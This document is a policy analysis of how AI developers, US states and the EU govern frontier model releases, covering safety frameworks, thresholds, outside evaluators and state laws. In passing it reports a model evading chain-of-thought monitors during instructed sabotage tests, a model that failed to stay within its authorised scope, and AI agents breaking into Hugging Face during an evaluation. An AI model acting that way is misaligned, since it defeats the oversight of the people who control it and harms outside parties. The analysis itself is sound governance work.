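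In the same announcement, OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. The safeguards had to protect against malicious users and against harmful actions the model might take of its own accord. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and set a stricter limit for accounts that looked risky. To catch unauthorised actions, it used monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

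OpenAI declined to give a release date that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but released the model two days later with the advanced cyber functions restricted, as it had announced. Reaching the framework's highest level therefore limited who could use those functions and delayed the model by a few weeks, but did not prevent a broad release.

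OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's internal monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade those monitors. OpenAI released the model despite this weakness in its monitoring and despite AISI's findings. The release did not clearly break the framework, since OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means.

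OpenAI also added an earlier check, which requires a model of this class to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff may use it.

### A cancelled release and a withdrawn promise

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported problem was the model's conduct, and no new capability was mentioned. That fits OpenAI's reading of the framework, under which safeguards for a Critical model must also cover harmful actions that no user asked for. The decision is also the best evidence that a company's internal checks can stop a commercially valuable release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

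Anthropic had changed its rule seven months earlier. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

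Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

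- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

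In other cases the company would "strongly consider" pausing, a point that it made explicit in an April amendment.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, because one company's pause does little if an equally dangerous model comes out elsewhere. But the remaining promise is weakest in a close race against careless competitors, the case that most worries Anthropic. It also depends on evidence that Anthropic will often lack about other companies' unreleased models. Unlike OpenAI, which gave up a release under an existing rule, Anthropic rewrote its rule before it had to give up anything.

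Version 3.0 also added checks, including regular Risk Reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other companies already impose, its board and the Trust must both approve the report.

### When is a threshold reached?

It can be hard to tell whether a threshold has been met, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. The company will count it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also count it as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning twice the normal rate. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

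Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as the company would normally expect in two. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two such years it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so growth by a factor of about 81 in a single year would meet the definition. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because doubling the input does not always double the progress.

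*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Because 1.5 is a lower limit, it does not by itself show that the company was below the threshold of 2. Showing that would also require an upper limit on the speed-up.

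Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. After examining a private version of the report and other internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

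The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR estimated that the rate since October 2025 was about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from her colleagues' work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had also changed the wording of the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. It clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. That may well be true, but the change narrowed the rule while the company was close to the threshold.

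Anthropic then revised its position in documents for investors. On 26 October, in its first public filing for a sale of shares, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

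The two statements are compatible, because the policy covers an acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. Forecasts are useful because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmark results, the research that caused it is over. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. The filing did not name the future models, the size of the expected speed-up or its date. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks to investors, which may explain why this news appeared first in a prospectus.

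Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better internal attempts to defeat the company's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already achieved part of the last goal by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the results of public reward programmes for its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It marked this work as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

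The determination could also affect Anthropic's promise to delay, which applies if the company is about to develop a highly capable model and no competitor is close. The forecast behind the November filing arguably meets the first condition, but the second is unlikely to hold while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

### Outside evaluators

Developers sometimes allow outsiders to check these judgements. METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example so far. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed Anthropic's staff and reached their own conclusions. Few government testers are known to have had comparable access to a company's research.

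METR could not publish everything it found, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public with METR's verdict and little of the reasoning behind it.

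Anthropic's policy has unusually specific rules for choosing such reviewers. They may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice. A full review is required only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so their review can expose a bad decision but will usually come too late to prevent it.

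Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could find problems earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them for the whole industry on 12 September and committed Anthropic to using them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. McCandlish described METR's review as a separate project that had started well before.

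An embedded evaluator can see problems during training and can compare what the company publishes with what it knows internally. The proposal gives evaluators access, but the company still decides whether to release a model. How useful evaluators are will depend on whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's consent, and METR's experience suggests that redaction will be the main point of dispute.

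### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed an accord on 29 September that would make some outside checking routine. The accord has four layers, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
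- An internal team checks whether these controls work and ensures that someone fixes any problem.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Until those standards exist, six auditors could apply six different measures, and a company could choose an auditor whose methods suited it.

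On 3 December officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. The White House statement, as reported by Reuters (CNA, 2026), gives each company until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day.

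An auditor who starts in December will have no minimum standard to audit against until late January, and the board committee may have to meet before any audit is complete. The milestones are also not tied to model releases, so a company could release a new model before its auditor had examined anything.

The accord is still useful because a board committee that receives an auditor's written warning cannot later claim ignorance, which may influence directors who worry about lawsuits. But the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a release.

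### Should developers judge their own models?

The best argument for these frameworks is that developers know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be critically dangerous, almost four weeks before the model's release. No government had to discover the problem or find a legal basis for acting. The company could also intervene during training, which most official release checks do not cover.

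Developers have the best access to information about their models, but they still have to look for it. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had missed an acceleration in its own research. Outside reviewers with the same access may also interpret the information differently.

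Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. When new recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 and Altman's quick pledge on embedded evaluators both support his argument. But these examples are mostly commitments to write, test and disclose, which are much easier for a company to accept than giving up a release. Competition seems to weaken harder commitments. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as its reason for dropping the old promise, and OpenAI's framework allows it to relax requirements in response to a rival.

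A company that decides whether its own model is safe has a conflict of interest, because it earns revenue if it approves the release. An opinion article in the Observer argues that no company should be the only judge, especially when the market rewards being first. OpenAI has been more cautious than this incentive would suggest. It classified Astra as Critical on debatable evidence and then shelved Astra's successor. However, both decisions came soon after a public scandal over Hugging Face, and a company may be less strict under less public scrutiny.

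The more serious problem is that developers can revise their own rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as the April amendment that let the Trust request an external review. A policy on such a fast-changing technology has to be open to revision, but the board that approves revisions is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and nobody outside the company can veto them. Carmakers also certify their own cars, but against standards that NHTSA has written and that they cannot amend.

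A developer could pause a model on the day it finds a problem but need someone else's agreement before resuming. Anthropic itself writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. In his November essay, Amodei asked lawmakers to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit California's transparency law and the European code of practice, under which some of developers' promises are no longer entirely voluntary.

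## State laws that hold developers to their own written rules

A developer that breaks its own safety framework usually answers to nobody outside the company. California has changed that for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Each law requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. In this section, "release" means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, whether one customer or the whole public. It does not include lending a model to an outside tester.

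### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislature first passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the tech industry objected. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced a narrower one, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener dropped the earlier bill's section on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they had that ability. The final law requires neither the ability nor the disclosure.

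The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers two classes of company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by moving computation from pre-training to post-training. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent billions on training but had sold little would have only the lighter duties.

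A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets and tests its thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute itself sets no thresholds, tests or safeguards. The company must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

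A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

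### Catastrophic risks and reportable incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
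- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, so it may exclude an attack in which a skilled hacker closely directs the model, however much damage it does. Britain's AISI thinks models could perform better in its hacking tests with a human guide, so human-directed attacks could well be the more dangerous kind.

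The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

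Under these definitions, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody and took place during an evaluation, although OpenAI designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request suggests the company did not think the existing law covered such incidents well.

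### One release under SB 53

Suppose a large developer trains a new model well past 10^26 operations and plans to sell access to it.

1. *Training.* The company needs a published framework, but it does not have to tell the state about the model.
2. *Testing.* Staff test the model against the company's own thresholds and decide whether the safeguards are adequate.
3. *Internal use.* The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's public records law.
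4. *Release.* The company publishes its transparency report and can release the model at the same moment. No official has to read the report first.
5. *Afterwards.* The company reports any critical safety incidents.

The attorney general can sue as soon as the company breaks one of these duties, even before the release, for example if the company uses the model internally in a way its framework forbids. An employee who works on safety can warn the attorney general, and SB 53 prohibits the company from retaliating. But the attorney general can seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the release can still go ahead.

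A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that could face it. Several violations could cost more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. Frontier developers with lower revenue also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 leaves California's older laws in place, and some of them offer stronger remedies. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

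Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and it pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

A court order could restrict how OpenAI develops and tests models, which no penalty under SB 53 can do. But the state filed this case four months after the attack and still has to win it. The judge may also have to decide what counts as a safe testing environment, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

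### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

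An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm. The amendments very probably removed this ban, since California has no such ban and keeping it would have left the largest difference between two laws that New York was trying to align. The amendments also cut the penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

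New York goes further than California in administering its law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act. The office might use these rules to specify how much detail a framework needs, without new legislation. It probably could not restore the ban on risky releases, because its rules must implement the act as it stands.

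Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also have an independent third party audit their compliance with their frameworks every year. They must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent duty in the other two states.

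| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Register of developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
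| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |

The full audit reports could be the most useful part of the Illinois law, because officials will receive them even if a company redacts the public version as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's review. The annual schedule is less helpful. OpenAI released Astra 69 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and at that pace each audit would cover about five models, most of them released months earlier.

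The tech industry group TechNet objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). This concern is reasonable if a company's framework is vague. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test it had promised, but OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks would require the auditor to decide what "sufficiently" means. Companies could reduce the problem by writing more precise commitments.

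Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so avoiding all of them would be costly for a developer. Congress could still override these laws. Anthropic's draft federal bill, one of several competing proposals, would displace some of the state rules, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Registers of developers

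New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The company also pays a share of the cost of running the disclosure system. Illinois has a similar filing requirement, and its emergency management agency may publish a list of compliant large developers, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*.

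Officials can use a register of developers to find out whom to call after an incident, whom to charge and whom to sue, but it contains nothing about what a model can do. China's list, by contrast, records services, and each new service needs its own entry before it opens to the public. In New York, a company that has already filed does not seem to need a new entry for each model, so the register cannot delay its later releases.

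Even the first filing is a weak barrier. AI Law Wiki puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If New York uses California's revenue threshold, that is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers. The register is useful mainly because it gives the state a contact for every developer operating there.

### California's auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could make developers' reports easier to trust. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom later ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

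The state will therefore keep the list of auditors and set standards for them, but it does not appear to license them. In November a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise.

The company being audited hires the auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest in these contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them.

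Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel suggested state officials could assign evaluations to auditors. This would probably do more for independence than licensing auditors, even if the company still paid for the evaluations. A licensed auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its client, but that reason mostly disappears if the client cannot choose its next auditor.

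An audit currently does more to inform a company and its customers about a model than to restrict what the company may do with it. The panel recommended making independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, which implies that the September laws did not require it. A developer that receives a bad report may therefore still be able to release the model, although the attorney general could use the report against it in a later lawsuit.

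### SB 53 after its first year

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, on 10 November 2026. The title comes from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Under that principle, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

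The study finds that several hypothetical risks became documented problems within a year of the law's passage. Models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and his colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They leave important choices, including how detailed a framework must be, to the officials who implement the law.

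Since finishing their work on the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few specialists are available to the state, the companies and independent evaluators. They are not evidence of bias, because they came after the work was done.

How much verification the law provides is disputed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute mostly supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 does not authorise it to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit.

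Outsiders can check whether a framework covers the ten required subjects, whether the company published a report by the release date and whether it explained changes to its rules. They can sometimes compare a reported result with a published threshold, although this is difficult when the threshold is defined only in words. But they can't tell from these documents whether the company ran a test properly or left a worrying result out of its summary. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would have to discover the deception, and the company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

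### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of this approach think governments do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, disclosure is meant to provide the information that future policy will need. The Carnegie study warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks.

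There is good evidence that flexibility is valuable. Anthropic's fixed evaluations soon went out of date, and China's testing standard still omits dangerous hacking skills. If California had written a hacking test into SB 53 in 2025, Astra would probably have made it obsolete within a year. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

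The argument from evidence is weaker, because companies that choose their own thresholds and tests produce reports that are hard to compare. Much of the information the state receives is also confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will include only anonymised and aggregated information. Legislators may therefore learn that incidents are becoming more common without learning which safeguards failed.

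### The problem of weak promises

A company can comply with SB 53 by making a weak promise and keeping it. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider additional safeguards for such a model. If both release such a model, the first has broken the law, while the second may have complied. The first could face a penalty because it promised more, and the simplest way to avoid that risk is to weaken its promise.

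The law discourages this to some extent, because a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it, and customers, journalists and investors may object. But the developer has 30 days to publish, so it could change a rule, release a model and disclose the new rule almost a month later.

Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards less than two months after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law contributed to the decision, but it allowed such a change as long as the company published and justified it.

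Developers may also be able to keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. A company could put only the commitments it is certain to meet in a separate compliance document, which OpenAI already has, and leave the rest in a voluntary policy. A court might reject this distinction, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk.

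A minimum standard would solve most of this problem, since no company could comply by promising less. Newsom's panel recommended one on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all developers. The panel also proposed shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state order an emergency shutdown.

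The baseline would have to be specific enough to exclude empty promises without requiring tests that soon become useless. The panel suggests drawing on national and international standards, but those are still developing. Its proposals also need legislation, which California's lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign it.

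## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, need a conformity assessment before they go on sale. The most powerful general-purpose models do not need one, but their developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must evaluate the models and reduce their risks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

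In this section, "release" means placing a model or system on the EU market, whether for one customer or for everyone. The Act covers "providers", the companies that develop AI and put it on the market, wherever they are headquartered (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### High-risk systems

Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that requires an outside assessment under its own safety law. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the uses in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

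The high-risk classification depends on what a system is for. It covers a simple program that ranks CVs, but a model does not qualify merely because it can break into a well-defended network. The high-risk rules therefore do little about the dangers that the British and American institutes test for.

A conformity assessment establishes that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider does this assessment alone for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The provider follows the procedure in Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

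1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. The sale can go ahead without an official reading the file.

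Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law, or substitute specifications from the Commission. If neither exists, or the provider has not fully applied them, a notified body, which is a testing organisation designated by a member state, must assess the system.

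The provider can normally choose its notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest that California's lawmakers worry about with AI auditors. A public authority instead assesses biometric systems that the police or immigration authorities will use.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Entry in the EU database | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider if it fully applies the standards, otherwise a notified body | Public, except for police and border uses | 2 December 2027 |
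| Critical infrastructure | The provider | National register only | 2 December 2027 |
| Education, employment, essential services, justice and elections | The provider | Public | 2 December 2027 |
| Law enforcement and migration | The provider | Not public | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | None | 2 August 2028 |

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, confirms that a manufacturer that adds AI to its product keeps this option, as long as it also applies standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

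The same regulation created a narrow pre-release check that the Commission controls. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for testing it before release. In practice, this will mostly apply to biometric systems. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf but are paid by the provider. The Commission appears to choose the body, so the assessor should be more independent than under the ordinary arrangement.

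A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a system can keep learning after its release without being reassessed. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III without a new law, although Parliament or the member states' governments can object.

### What the database shows

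Under Article 49, a provider must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database before release. The public can see the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and any certificate from a notified body. The entry does not include the technical documentation or test results, so readers can see that the provider considers the system lawful but cannot check the evidence.

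The provider enters the information in the database itself and does not wait for permission. If an entry is missing and the provider does not correct this, Article 83 requires the national authority to restrict the system or have it withdrawn. Registration is therefore a duty to notify, unlike in China, where a service cannot lawfully open to the public until officials have issued its registry number.

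Providers can also decide that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They must document the decision and register the system. The original Act also required them to publish a short summary of their grounds, but the 2026 regulation removed this requirement to reduce paperwork. The public can still see which exemption the provider relied on. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but they now have less information to help them decide when to ask. The change is not worthwhile, because a provider that has already written the assessment could summarise it in a few minutes.

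### Why these duties moved to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before that deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

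Parliament and the member states gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. A provider cannot easily show compliance with a general requirement such as "accuracy" until someone has specified how to measure it.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that sells even one copy of a CV-ranking system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private company has a reason to release early and then avoid significant design changes.

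### The 10^25 presumption

The second route applies to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. All providers of such models have documentation and copyright duties. Safety duties apply only to the higher tier of models with "systemic risk".

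A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A common approximation for the main training run is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

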